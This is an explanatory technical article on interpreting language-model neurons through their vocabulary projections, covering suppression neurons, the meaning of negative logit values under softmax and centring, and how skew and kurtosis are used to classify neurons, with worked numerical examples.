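# Suppression neurons and negative logit effects: reading the sign and shape of a neuron's vocabulary projection

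## Neurons, output vectors and the projection onto the vocabulary

A suppression neuron is a unit inside a language model whose direct effect is to make a small group of tokens less likely to come next. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found one that lowers the scores of tokens containing an opening parenthesis. Researchers can find such a neuron without running the model on any text. They take the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the model's internal state and multiply it by the matrix that turns internal states into token scores, which gives one number for every token in the vocabulary. When the neuron's activation is positive, it raises the scores of tokens with positive numbers and lowers the scores of tokens with negative ones. In many models the activation can also be negative, which reverses these effects. Most people who read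 these lists of numbers have looked only at the highest ones. The lowest numbers and the overall shape of the list got attention later, and researchers still disagree about parts of their meaning.

### From tokens to logits

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A leading space or a capital letter makes a different token, so a common word like "on" has four entries in the vocabulary. At every position in a text, the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary to come next.

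GPT-2 is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. It first looks up the current token's embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest. A stack of blocks then updates this vector, with 12 blocks in the smallest model and 48 in the largest. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and an MLP layer (often called a feed-forward layer), which processes each position separately.

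Both layers add their output to the vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. Each layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer's output cancels it.

After the last block the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it with the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row per token. The dot product of a token's row with the final vector is the token's logit, its raw score. Logits can be any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

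$$p_t = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_s e^{\ell_s}}$$

where $\ell_t$ is the logit of token $t$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

### A single neuron

An MLP layer consists of neurons working side by side, 3,072 per layer in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in GPT-2 medium. A neuron takes the dot product of the (normalised) residual stream $x$ with its input weights $w_{in}$, adds a bias $b$, and passes the result through an activation function $\sigma$. The outcome is a single number, the activation $a$. The neuron then adds its output vector $w_{out}$ to the residual stream, scaled by that number:

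$$a = \sigma(w_{in} \cdot x + b), \qquad \text{contribution} = a \, w_{out}$$

Only the activation $a$ depends on the input. The output vector is fixed after training, so a neuron can push the residual stream only along one line, by a distance that depends on $a$. Whether it can also push backwards along that line depends on the activation function, which varies between models.

- ReLU, $\max(0, x)$, returns zero for every negative input, so the activation is never negative. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied neurons of this kind in Meta's OPT models.
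- GeLU, $x\,\Phi(x)$ with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, lets the activation go slightly negative, down to about −0.17. GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open research models, use it.
- SwiGLU gives each neuron a second set of input weights and multiplies two terms, $\mathrm{Swish}(w_{gate} \cdot x) \cdot (w_{in} \cdot x)$, where $\mathrm{Swish}(x)$ is $x$ times its own sigmoid; the second term can take any value, so the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative.

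Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced two gated layers, SwiGLU, which uses Swish, and GEGLU, which uses GeLU. Both predicted missing text somewhat better than ReLU or GeLU layers with the same number of parameters. Shazeer had no theory of why, and credited "divine benevolence". Many later models adopted the gated design. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with SwiGLU, and Google's Gemma uses GEGLU, according to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025). Much of what follows about GPT-2 therefore concerns a type of neuron that current open models have mostly dropped.

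### The projection and the direct path

The vocabulary projection of a neuron is

$$z = W_U \, w_{out}$$

a list of 50,257 numbers in GPT-2, one per token. It is useful because matrix multiplication is linear. If the residual stream is $x$ before the neuron acts, then

$$W_U (x + a\,w_{out}) = W_U x + a\,z$$

and the neuron has moved the logit of token $t$ by $a \, z_t$. With $z_t = 0.5$ and an activation of 4, the logit rises by 2. With $z_t = -0.5$ it falls by 2. (What that does to the token's probability depends on the other logits too.)

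Gurnee and colleagues call the projection an approximation of the neuron's effect, and it is approximate for two reasons. The smaller reason is the normalisation before the unembedding, which subtracts the mean of the final vector and divides by its standard deviation. Elhage and colleagues note that the fixed part of such a step can be merged into the neighbouring weights, which leaves a scaling factor that varies with the input. This factor is the same positive number for every token in the vocabulary, so it changes the size of the neuron's effect but not which tokens go up or down, or by how much relative to one another.

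The larger reason is that later layers also take in what the neuron wrote. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, splits the logits accordingly. For a component that adds a vector $v$ to the residual stream,

$$\text{logits} = W_U v + W_U R(v)$$

where $R$ stands for everything the rest of the network computes afterwards. The first term is the direct effect and the second the indirect one. The projection covers the first term only. For a neuron in the last MLP layer there is no second term, and apart from the normalisation the projection is the whole story. For a neuron in layer 3 of 24 it is still correct arithmetic, but about a path that may carry only a small part of what the neuron does. A neuron that helps a later layer recognise a French sentence, say, could matter a great deal and have a projection that looks like noise.

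Reading any internal vector through W_U also assumes that early layers represent things in the same directions as the last layer. This way of reading vectors comes from the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. The logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer and shows which tokens score highest. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes this as asking which token the model would produce if all later blocks added nothing. In GPT-2, the middle layers gave sensible guesses, while the earliest sometimes gave nonsense.

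The architecture doesn't guarantee that layers share coordinates, since each layer could in principle rotate the vector before working on it. According to nostalgebraist, GPT-2 mostly keeps one set of directions because every layer adds to its input, which makes leaving the vector alone the easy default, and because weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) favours many small changes over a few big ones. Shared coordinates are therefore a tendency, strongest near the output. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, names the assumption of shared coordinates as the main limitation of projecting onto the vocabulary.

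### Tied embeddings

GPT-2's unembedding matrix is the transpose of its embedding matrix, $W_U = W_E^\top$, so the same vector is used to represent a token as input and to score it as output. Press and Wolf recommended tying the two matrices in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016), where tying improved the predictions of recurrent networks and reduced the number of parameters.

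Models now differ in whether they tie the embedding and unembedding matrices, largely according to size. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as models that tie them. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 models tie them up to 4 billion parameters but not from 8 billion upward, and that OLMo 2, DeepSeek-V3 and all Pythia models keep them separate.

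Weight tying especially affects how to interpret negative values in a projection. In a tied model, an output vector that points away from a token's unembedding row also points away from that token's input embedding. The same negative value could therefore mean that the neuron makes the token a less likely continuation, or that it removes what remains of the token's input embedding after the model has read it.

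A tied matrix is shaped more by its output role than by its input role, so treating it as an output matrix is mostly right. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model. After fitting a linear map between the matrices, they found that the tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied output matrix and 0.525 with the untied input matrix. The two versions were trained on different editions of the dataset, so the comparison is imperfect, but GPT-Neo and Pythia gave the same ordering. They attribute the imbalance to early training, when the learning signal from the output side is much larger.

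Tying the input embedding to the unembedding does not necessarily make early layers readable. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, make a similar assumption when choosing which layers to project. In Llama 3.1, which does not tie, they use only layers 18 and 22, where the residual stream fits the unembedding best. In Gemma 2 they also use layer 4 because, they argue, tied embeddings make the projection geometrically valid there. The argument seems fair for a neuron's input weights, because the residual stream at layer 4 should still hold much of the input embedding. It is weaker for output vectors, because tying made the early layers of OLMo-1B harder to read as predictions. Lopardo and colleagues fitted a learned correction to each layer before reading it through the unembedding, and at the input layer the tied model's reading was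 still about 9.2 bits away from its final prediction, compared with about 7.0 for the untied model.

### Promotion and elimination

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) did the most to establish the practice of reading single neurons by their top tokens, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They studied the 12-layer GPT-2 and WikiLM, a 16-layer model with a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words, trained on Wikipedia text. They drew ten output vectors (which they called "value vectors") at random from each layer, ranked the vocabulary by each vector's projection, and gave the 30 highest tokens to graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. A pattern counted if at least four of the 30 tokens shared it. For one GPT-2 vector, the highest-ranked tokens included drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar and sushi.

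The annotators could assign 55.1 percent of the top tokens in WikiLM to some concept, and 37 percent in GPT-2. For random vectors with the same mean and spread, the figures were 22.7 and 16 percent. So the projections carry information, though the annotators noticed no pattern in most of GPT-2's top tokens. Geva and colleagues think these percentages are underestimates, because the task is hard, taking 8.5 minutes per vector on average, and many tokens are fragments of words. They also checked the effect of normalisation by applying it to the output vectors before projecting. The top-30 lists with and without it had an average overlap of 64.5 percent, measured as shared tokens over all tokens in either list, or 23 to 24 shared tokens out of 30.

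An intervention gave some causal support to interpreting vectors by their top tokens. Geva and colleagues picked ten GPT-2 vectors whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank", and held their activations at 3 while the model continued prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 percent, though the text became somewhat less fluent.

They then asked whether neurons bring a token to the top of the ranking by pushing it up or by pushing other tokens down. Using 2,000 Wikipedia sentences, they collected two kinds of event in WikiLM and a 24-layer GPT-2. In the first, an MLP layer moved the model's eventual prediction into first place, where it stayed, and in the second, an MLP layer moved the leading candidate out of first place. For each event, they took the ten neurons with the largest contributions in that layer and recorded how much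 each one raised or lowered the token's logit.

| Model | What happened to the token | Highest score | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | rose to first place | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 | fell from first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM | rose to first place | 1.2 | under 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM | fell from first place | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

A few neurons strongly promoted the tokens that rose. The tokens that fell had a mean score near zero, which suggests that the neurons did not push them down on balance and that other tokens overtook them. Geva and colleagues concluded that MLP layers work by promoting tokens.

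That is a fair reading of the leading candidate's net movement, at least in GPT-2. But the table has many large negative scores, and the most negative ones, −4.9 on average, fell on tokens that were rising. Neurons that lower a leading candidate are evidently common, but in these events other neurons outweighed them. The test also follows only one token per event and ten neurons, which typically contribute about 5 percent of the layer's total, so it can't show what the other neurons do or what happens to tokens further down the ranking.

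The pattern also failed to hold in the last layers (23 and 24 in GPT-2, 14 to 16 in WikiLM), where the projection is most trustworthy. Some of the largest contributions there sharply lowered the leading candidate's score. Geva and colleagues traced the extreme scores to small clusters of neurons, 1.7 percent of the total in GPT-2. Although these neurons were lowering the top candidate, they were described by the high end of their projections, as promoting rare tokens in the upper layers and very common tokens throughout. Geva and colleagues also noticed that some of the largest contributions in GPT-2 came from neurons with negative activations, which lower the scores of their 30 "top" tokens.

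Voita and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that earlier work had understood a neuron's influence only through its top projections. The top thirty tokens, for example, are 0.06 percent of GPT-2's 50,257-token vocabulary. The earlier work left open what a strongly negative value means for the prediction, and whether the shape of the full set of values can distinguish kinds of neurons.

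## What a negative value in the projection means

A neuron with activation $a$ multiplies the numerator of token $t$'s softmax probability by $e^{a z_t}$, where $z_t$ is the token's value in the projection. When $a$ is positive, a negative value shrinks the numerator, but the token still becomes more likely if the neuron shrinks the denominator by a larger factor. Geva and colleagues derive the usual rule, that the probability goes up when $a z_t$ is positive and down when it is negative, by treating the denominator as a constant. All tokens share the denominator, but the neuron changes it.

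### Adding the same number to every logit

Take a vocabulary of five tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, and leave out the final normalisation for now. One last-layer neuron changes the five logits by (−2, 0, 0, 0, 0), and another changes them by (0, 2, 2, 2, 2). The first looks like a suppression neuron, and the second seems to promote four tokens. The leading token's new probability is

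$$\frac{0.5\,e^{-2}}{0.5\,e^{-2} + 0.5} = 0.119 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5\,e^{2}} = 0.119$$

The other four tokens end up at 0.352, 0.264, 0.176 and 0.088 in both cases. The two sets of effects differ by 2 at every token, which becomes a common factor of $e^2$ that cancels between the numerator and denominator of the softmax. "Suppresses one token" and "promotes four tokens" therefore describe the same change in the probabilities.

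When one token overtakes another, only the difference between their scores matters, so it is equally correct to say that the neurons pushed the first one up or the second one down. Choosing between these descriptions requires a baseline, such as the average token. This is a problem for Geva and colleagues' conclusion that MLP layers work by promoting tokens, which treats a raw score of zero as neutral.

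### Centring the unembedding

Adding the same vector $v$ to every row of the unembedding adds $v \cdot w_{out}$ to every entry of a neuron's projection, where $w_{out}$ is the neuron's output vector, but doesn't change the model's output probabilities. If $w_{out}$ is nonzero, we can choose $v$ to make every entry of the projection negative or every entry positive.

Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, proves a related result about the token vectors themselves. In an example with five labels, two of the vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Adding (−0.75, −0.75) to all five vectors changes that similarity to −1 without changing the model's probabilities for any input.

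Analysts usually remove the ambiguity by centring: they subtract the average row of the unembedding from every row. This subtracts the projection's mean from each of its values,

$$z'_t = z_t - \frac{1}{V}\sum_s z_s$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Both neurons in the example then have the projection (−1.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4). In TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, the documentation of a software library for interpretability research, the developers explain that centring keeps analysts from being misled by components that add the same amount to every logit. Gurnee and colleagues centre for the same reason. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses the same subtraction after each training step, to keep logits small and avoid rounding errors. Probabilities, loss and gradients stay the same.

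*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studies how later parts of a model compensate for a part that researchers have removed. It notes that centring the logits hides any compensation that raises all tokens equally. This loss seems harmless, because such compensation does not affect the output.

After centring, a negative value means "below the average token", where a rare word fragment counts as much as "the" in the average. Subtracting this average is a convention. Subtracting the median, or an average weighted by how often tokens occur in text, would be just as faithful to the model but would change the sign of some values near zero. The choice can matter a lot for a neuron that affects a large part of the vocabulary, but it hardly matters for one that acts on a few tokens. For example, lowering 300 tokens by 2 each moves the mean of GPT-2's 50,257 values by only 0.012.

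TransformerLens centred the unembedding by default before version 3. Version 3 leaves the original weights unchanged unless the user asks for processing. Two people who load the same model with default settings can therefore find different signs for the same neuron and token if they use different versions.

### The exact change in probability

Before the neuron acts, token $t$ has logit $\ell_t$ and probability $p_t = e^{\ell_t}/Z$, with $Z$ the softmax denominator. Afterwards its logit is $\ell_t + a z_t$. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the new probability by the old $Z$ gives

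$$p'_t = \frac{p_t\, e^{a z_t}}{\sum_s p_s\, e^{a z_s}}$$

and taking logarithms gives the change:

$$\Delta \log p_t = a z_t - \log \sum_s p_s\, e^{a z_s}$$

The first term is the neuron's effect on the token's own logit. The second is the same for every token and depends on what the model was already predicting. Adding a constant to all the $z$ values changes both terms equally, so centring the unembedding doesn't change the result.

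For small effects this simplifies to

$$\Delta \log p_t \approx a\,(z_t - \bar z_p), \qquad \bar z_p = \sum_s p_s z_s$$

where $\bar z_p$ is the average of the projection weighted by the current probabilities. Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation as Probability Transport*, use the same first-order formula in work on training one model to imitate another. They point out that no probability can change in isolation. If a small step raises one logit and lowers another by the same amount, the probabilities of all the other tokens change too, although their logits haven't moved. They fall if the raised token was the likelier of the two, and rise if it was the less likely one.

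With a positive activation, a token loses probability exactly when its value is below a threshold:

$$z_t < \frac{1}{a} \log \sum_s p_s\, e^{a z_s}$$

When the neuron's activation is positive, a token gains probability only if its value in the projection is above a threshold, which is zero only by coincidence. For weak activations, the threshold is close to $\bar z_p$, the mean of the projection weighted by the tokens' probabilities, so it depends mostly on the tokens that are likely in the current context. As the activation grows, the threshold rises towards the highest value in the projection, until only the tokens with that value still gain. When the activation is negative, tokens below the threshold gain instead.

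A suppression neuron is defined as one that lowers a few tokens and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. The formula shows that this is true of the other tokens' logits, but not always of their probabilities. Suppose a neuron lowers the logits of all year tokens by 2. If the years' combined probability is 0.9, it drops to 0.55, and every other token becomes 4.5 times as likely. If it is 0.001, every other token becomes less than 0.1 percent more likely.

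When a neuron suppresses a token, the other tokens gain the probability it loses, in proportion to the probability they already have. This follows from the softmax derivatives, which *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) applies to reinforcement learning. The derivative of one token's probability with respect to another token's logit is minus the product of their two probabilities. In the five-token example, each of the four other tokens becomes 1.76 times as likely, so the runner-up gains the most in absolute terms. A neuron that only lowers the leading token therefore mostly raises the probability of the next most likely tokens, whatever they are.

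### A negative value with a rising probability

Now take six tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and four times 0.005, and a neuron with the projection (−3, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The values add up to zero, so the projection is already centred. At an activation of 1 the sum in the formula is

$$0.90\,e^{-3} + 0.08\,e^{-1} + 0.02\,e = 0.1286$$

and its logarithm, the threshold, is −2.05. The second token's value of −1 lies well above that. Its log probability changes by −1 + 2.05 = 1.05, which takes its probability from 0.08 to about 0.23. The neuron has lowered its logit and almost tripled its probability, because it lowered the dominant token much more.

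The first-order formula gives the right direction here but the wrong size, so effects this large require the exact formula. With a weighted mean of −2.76, the first-order formula would predict a rise to about 0.46.

A different context can reverse the outcome. If the first two tokens swap probabilities, so the second starts at 0.90 and the first at 0.08, the threshold rises to −0.94. The second token's value of −1 is now just below the threshold, so its probability falls from 0.90 to 0.85. A positive value doesn't guarantee a higher probability either. In the original context, a neuron with all the signs reversed, (3, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1), raises the second token's logit but cuts its probability from 0.08 to 0.012.

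The strength of the activation matters as well. For the original neuron and context, the probabilities are:

| Activation | First token (value −3) | Second token (value −1) | Each of the other four (value +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.172 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 0.348 | 0.229 | 0.106 |
| 1.5 | 0.085 | 0.152 | 0.191 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.067 | 0.230 |

While the first token's probability collapses, the second token's rises. It peaks near an activation of 0.95, returns to its starting value near 1.9, and falls below that value at higher activations. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports such a "bump" for steering, in which researchers add a chosen vector to a model's internal state at different strengths. So even with a fixed context and a positive activation, a value of −1 doesn't determine whether the token's probability rises or falls.

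### Odds and the final normalisation

Comparisons between two tokens are simpler, because the denominator is the same for both. *MetaSteer* (2026) sets out the algebra: the difference between two log probabilities is just the difference between the two logits. For a neuron this gives

$$\frac{p'_t}{p'_s} = \frac{p_t}{p_s}\, e^{a(z_t - z_s)}$$

The change in the odds between two tokens doesn't depend on the centring or on the other tokens. In the table, the first token starts out 11.25 times as likely as the second. Their values differ by 2, so at an activation of 1 the ratio falls by a factor of $e^2$, to 1.52, and at 2 it falls by the same factor again, to 0.21. Probably the most useful thing a reader can take from the projection in every context is that a positive activation shifts the odds away from tokens with lower values and towards tokens with higher ones.

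The effect on the odds is exponential in the activation, as *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also derives for steering between concepts. If two vocabulary tokens have projection values that differ by 1, an activation of 1 changes the odds between them by a factor of 2.7, and an activation of 5 changes them by a factor of 148. So a neuron's average activation is a poor guide to its effect on the few tokens where it is most active.

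All of this still leaves out the final normalisation. The neuron's own output changes the divisor in that step, the residual stream's standard deviation, from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$, say. Apart from a constant bias, the token's logit then goes from $\ell_t$ to

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\ell_t + \frac{a z_t}{\sigma'}$$

The first term rescales all the logits the model already had. If the neuron makes the residual stream larger, the logits move closer together, and likely tokens lose probability even when their values are zero. Halving every logit in the five-token example would take the leading token from 0.5 to 0.34 and the last one from 0.05 to 0.11, without changing their order. (A few neurons, called entropy neurons, work mainly in this way.)

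The error from ignoring this can be large. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured it for the attention heads of the smallest GPT-2, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They used a fixed divisor to estimate each head's effect on the logit of the correct next token, then compared the estimate with the actual change after subtracting the head's output and normalising again. On average, the estimates were off by 49 percent of the size of the true effect. The error was zero in a version of the model they had retrained to work with a fixed divisor.

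A single neuron usually writes much less to the residual stream than an attention head does, so the error from treating the divisor as constant should be smaller for most neurons. The TransformerLens developers give similar advice in their notes, *further comments*. They say this approximation is mostly fine, except for a part of the model that supplies a good fraction of the residual stream's size.

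### Four claims and their evidence

Descriptions of suppression neurons often conflate four claims about a token: that its value in the projection is negative, and that the neuron lowers the token's logit, its probability, and its rank. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, define these neurons by their effect on probability but detect them from the projection.

A negative value is a property of the weights. Researchers can check it using the neuron's output vector, the unembedding and a stated convention for the zero point, without running the model on any text, so they can classify every neuron in a model at once.

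Showing that a neuron lowers a logit requires its activation on actual text, or at least the sign of that activation. For a neuron in the last layer, that is nearly enough, apart from the changing divisor. For an earlier neuron, later layers may cancel the direct effect, so one has to run the model with and without the neuron's contribution and compare the centred logits. Logits can also reveal effects that probabilities hide. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, uses both measures partly because a component can push an answer's logit well below average when the answer's probability is already near zero.

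Testing a claim about probability requires the full set of logits at each position, with and without the neuron. Some of the test texts should make the suppressed tokens likely, since otherwise their probabilities can't fall much. When the neuron acts on a group of tokens, the natural measure is the group's total probability. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses a similar measure for tasks with several correct two-digit answers, summing the probabilities of the correct numbers and subtracting those of the incorrect ones.

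It isn't safe to measure logits and report the result as probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared the two measures for the same interventions on the MLP layers of the largest GPT-2, which were meant to find where the model recalls facts. The last token of the subject's name stood out by a ratio of 4.33 in probability, but only 1.22 in logit differences.

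Rank depends on the gaps between tokens' logits. Token $t$ falls behind a token $s$ that was below it only if $a(z_s - z_t)$ is larger than the gap $\ell_t - \ell_s$. Adding a constant to all logits or rescaling them does not change rank. Rank determines what a model writes if it always picks the top token, but it is a coarse measure. In a GPT-2 medium example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), the answer's rank jumped at the layer where its logit passed those of its last competitors, but did not reflect any other change. The guide therefore recommends continuous measures for exploring a model and accepts discrete ones for confirming a result.

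A token's probability and rank can move in opposite directions. In the table above, the second token is almost twice as likely at an activation of 1.5 as it was at the start, but it has dropped from second place to fifth. At an activation of 1, the first token is still in first place even though it has lost more than half of its probability.

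## Variance, skew and kurtosis of a projection

GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, too many for anyone to read every projection by eye. Gurnee and colleagues therefore sort neurons by the variance, skew and kurtosis of their projections. They call neurons with high kurtosis and positive skew prediction neurons, those with high kurtosis and negative skew suppression neurons, and those with high variance partition neurons.

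The statistics treat the projection as a plain list of $V$ numbers in which every token counts once, however rare it is in text. With $\mu$ for the mean of the list,

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t (z_t - \mu)^2, \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{z_t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{z_t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ measures the width of the histogram. Skew measures its lopsidedness: cubing keeps the sign, so a long tail on the low side makes the skew negative. Kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from a few distant values. A token one standard deviation from the mean adds 1 to the sum, and a token ten standard deviations away adds 10,000. (High kurtosis is often described as a sharp peak, but the tails produce it. A few extreme tokens inflate $\sigma$, and everything else then looks narrow by comparison.)

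A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Avrahamy and colleagues report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, so their values may need converting before they are compared with another paper's.

Adding a constant to every value of the projection changes none of the three statistics, so they don't depend on the choice of zero point, which can change the sign of a single value. Lengthening the output vector raises the variance but leaves skew and kurtosis unchanged. A neuron that lowers 350 tokens by 0.001 can therefore have the same skew and kurtosis as one that lowers them by 2. Negating the output vector flips the sign of the skew and leaves the variance and kurtosis unchanged.

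Variance alone gives little information about a projection's shape. The variance is 1 if half the vocabulary is at +1 and half at −1, if the values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, or if one token in a vocabulary of about 50,000 moves by 224 and the others are unchanged.

A projection's variance, skew and kurtosis depend only on the weights. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) studies models that run the same block of layers several times. It counts the prediction and suppression neurons in each layer and notes that the counts cannot change between passes, because every pass uses the same weights.

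### Raw product or cosine

Researchers compute these statistics on two different lists. One is the raw product $W_U w_{out}$. The other is the cosine similarity between the output vector and each token's row $u_t$ of the unembedding:

$$\cos_t = \frac{z_t}{\lVert u_t \rVert \, \lVert w_{out} \rVert}$$

Dividing by the length of the output vector only rescales the list, but dividing by the length of $u_t$ changes its shape because token vectors differ in length. The raw product gives what the neuron adds to each logit, ignoring the final normalisation. The cosine measures how closely the output vector aligns with each token's direction, so it can be high even when the token's vector is too short for the neuron to have much effect on its logit.

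The difference can affect whether a neuron counts as peaked. Suppose the cosines follow a normal distribution, and one token, whose cosine is an unremarkable three standard deviations from the mean, has a vector ten times as long as the others. In the raw product, that token lies 30 standard deviations from the mean and raises the kurtosis from 3 to more than 18. Avrahamy and colleagues had this problem with under-trained tokens, whose vectors have extreme lengths, and excluded those tokens.

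Ordinary variation in the length of token vectors has a similar, milder effect. If half of the tokens have vectors twice as long as the other half, an output vector pointing in a random direction has a raw kurtosis of about 4.1, even though it doesn't single out any tokens.

Cosines give a token with a tiny vector as much weight as any other, even though the neuron barely changes its logit. Centring the unembedding also changes the length and direction of every row, so it can change the skew and kurtosis of the cosines, but not those of the raw product. Gurnee and colleagues show example neurons as histograms of the raw product, but compute their layer-by-layer statistics from cosines with the centred unembedding.

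The raw product seems better for a claim about logits, as long as the result isn't due to a few very long token vectors. Computing both is quick and would reveal most cases where it is.

### Clean cases

Take a neuron that lowers 350 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens by 1 and leaves the rest at zero. (There are about that many whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, the range Gurnee and colleagues use for their year neurons.) The share of lowered tokens is $p = 350/50{,}257 = 0.00696$. The mean is $-p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)} = 0.083$, so the lowered tokens lie 11.94 standard deviations below the mean and all the others 0.08 above it. Averaging the cubes and fourth powers gives

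$$\text{skew} = -\frac{1-2p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -11.9, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 3 = 142$$

The kurtosis does not depend on how far the neuron lowers the tokens. When the fraction $p$ of tokens it lowers is small, the kurtosis is close to $1/p$, so dividing the vocabulary size by the kurtosis gives roughly the number of tokens lowered.

This makes kurtosis depend on the size of the vocabulary. In Gemma 2, which has 256,000 tokens, a neuron that lowers the logits of 350 of them equally would have a kurtosis of about 729. A neuron acting on a given number of tokens therefore passes the same cut-off more easily in Gemma 2 than in GPT-2.

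The table covers some other shapes. The last row is calculated assuming a normally distributed background with a standard deviation of 1 across the whole vocabulary, including the 350 lowered tokens.

| What the neuron does | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers 350 tokens by 1 | 0.007 | −11.9 | 142 |
| Raises 350 tokens by 1 | 0.007 | 11.9 | 142 |
| Raises half the vocabulary by 1, lowers the other half by 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
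| Lowers one token by 1 | 0.00002 | −224 | 50,255 |
| Raises 175 tokens by 1, lowers another 175 by 1 | 0.007 | 0 | 144 |
| Lowers 350 tokens by 3, with background noise | 1.06 | −0.17 | 3.5 |

A projection split evenly between two values has the lowest possible kurtosis, 1, because every token lies exactly one standard deviation from the mean. A single extreme token gives the highest kurtosis possible for a list of this length. Ranking neurons by kurtosis therefore favours neurons that act on one or two tokens over those that act on a whole category, such as years or pronouns.

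### Two-sided and noisy projections

The neuron that raises 175 tokens and lowers 175 others has a slightly higher kurtosis than the clean suppression neuron, but its two tails cancel in the skew. Under a rule that requires clearly positive or negative skew, it counts as neither a promotion nor a suppression neuron, although it does both. Using only the sign of the skew is arguably worse, because a real projection never has a skew of exactly zero, so the label depends on which tail happens to be slightly heavier.

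A real neuron's output vector can contain both a positive and a negative tail. Avrahamy and colleagues split the output vector of one Gemma 2 neuron into components and found some with skew as high as 8.7 and others around −4.2. Their method searches for components with heavy tails, so these values don't describe the shape of the whole projection, but they suggest that a one-word label would leave out part of what this neuron does.

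Noise can also keep the kurtosis low when a small group of tokens is shifted. The 350 tokens in the last row of the table sit three standard deviations below where they would otherwise be, yet the kurtosis is only 3.5. They make up 0.7 percent of the vocabulary, and at that distance the fourth powers of their deviations don't outweigh those of the other 49,907 tokens.

Real backgrounds are not exactly normal. The random direction with uneven token lengths had a kurtosis of 4.1, so it would rank above this neuron, which has a kurtosis of 3.5. If the background were exactly normal and the tokens independent, 3.5 would still be a clear signal, because the kurtosis of 50,257 independent normal draws rarely differs from 3 by more than about 0.05.

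A person reading the bottom of the list would easily find the suppressed set. About 57 tokens would lie more than four standard deviations below the background's mean, and all but one or two of them would belong to that set. Reading the lowest tokens can therefore reveal a coherent group that is not apparent from the kurtosis of the whole list.

### Kurtosis and squared skew

Skew and kurtosis are not independent. For any list of numbers that aren't all the same,

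$$\text{kurtosis} \geq \text{skew}^2 + 1$$

This is Pearson's inequality, which *Skewness, kurtosis and Newton's inequality* (2013) proves for finite lists, along with an upper limit on kurtosis. The lower limit follows from the standardised values $x_t = (z_t - \mu)/\sigma$, which have mean 0 and variance 1. If $s$ is the skew, the average of $(x_t^2 - s x_t - 1)^2$ expands to kurtosis $- s^2 - 1$, which can't be negative because it is an average of squares.

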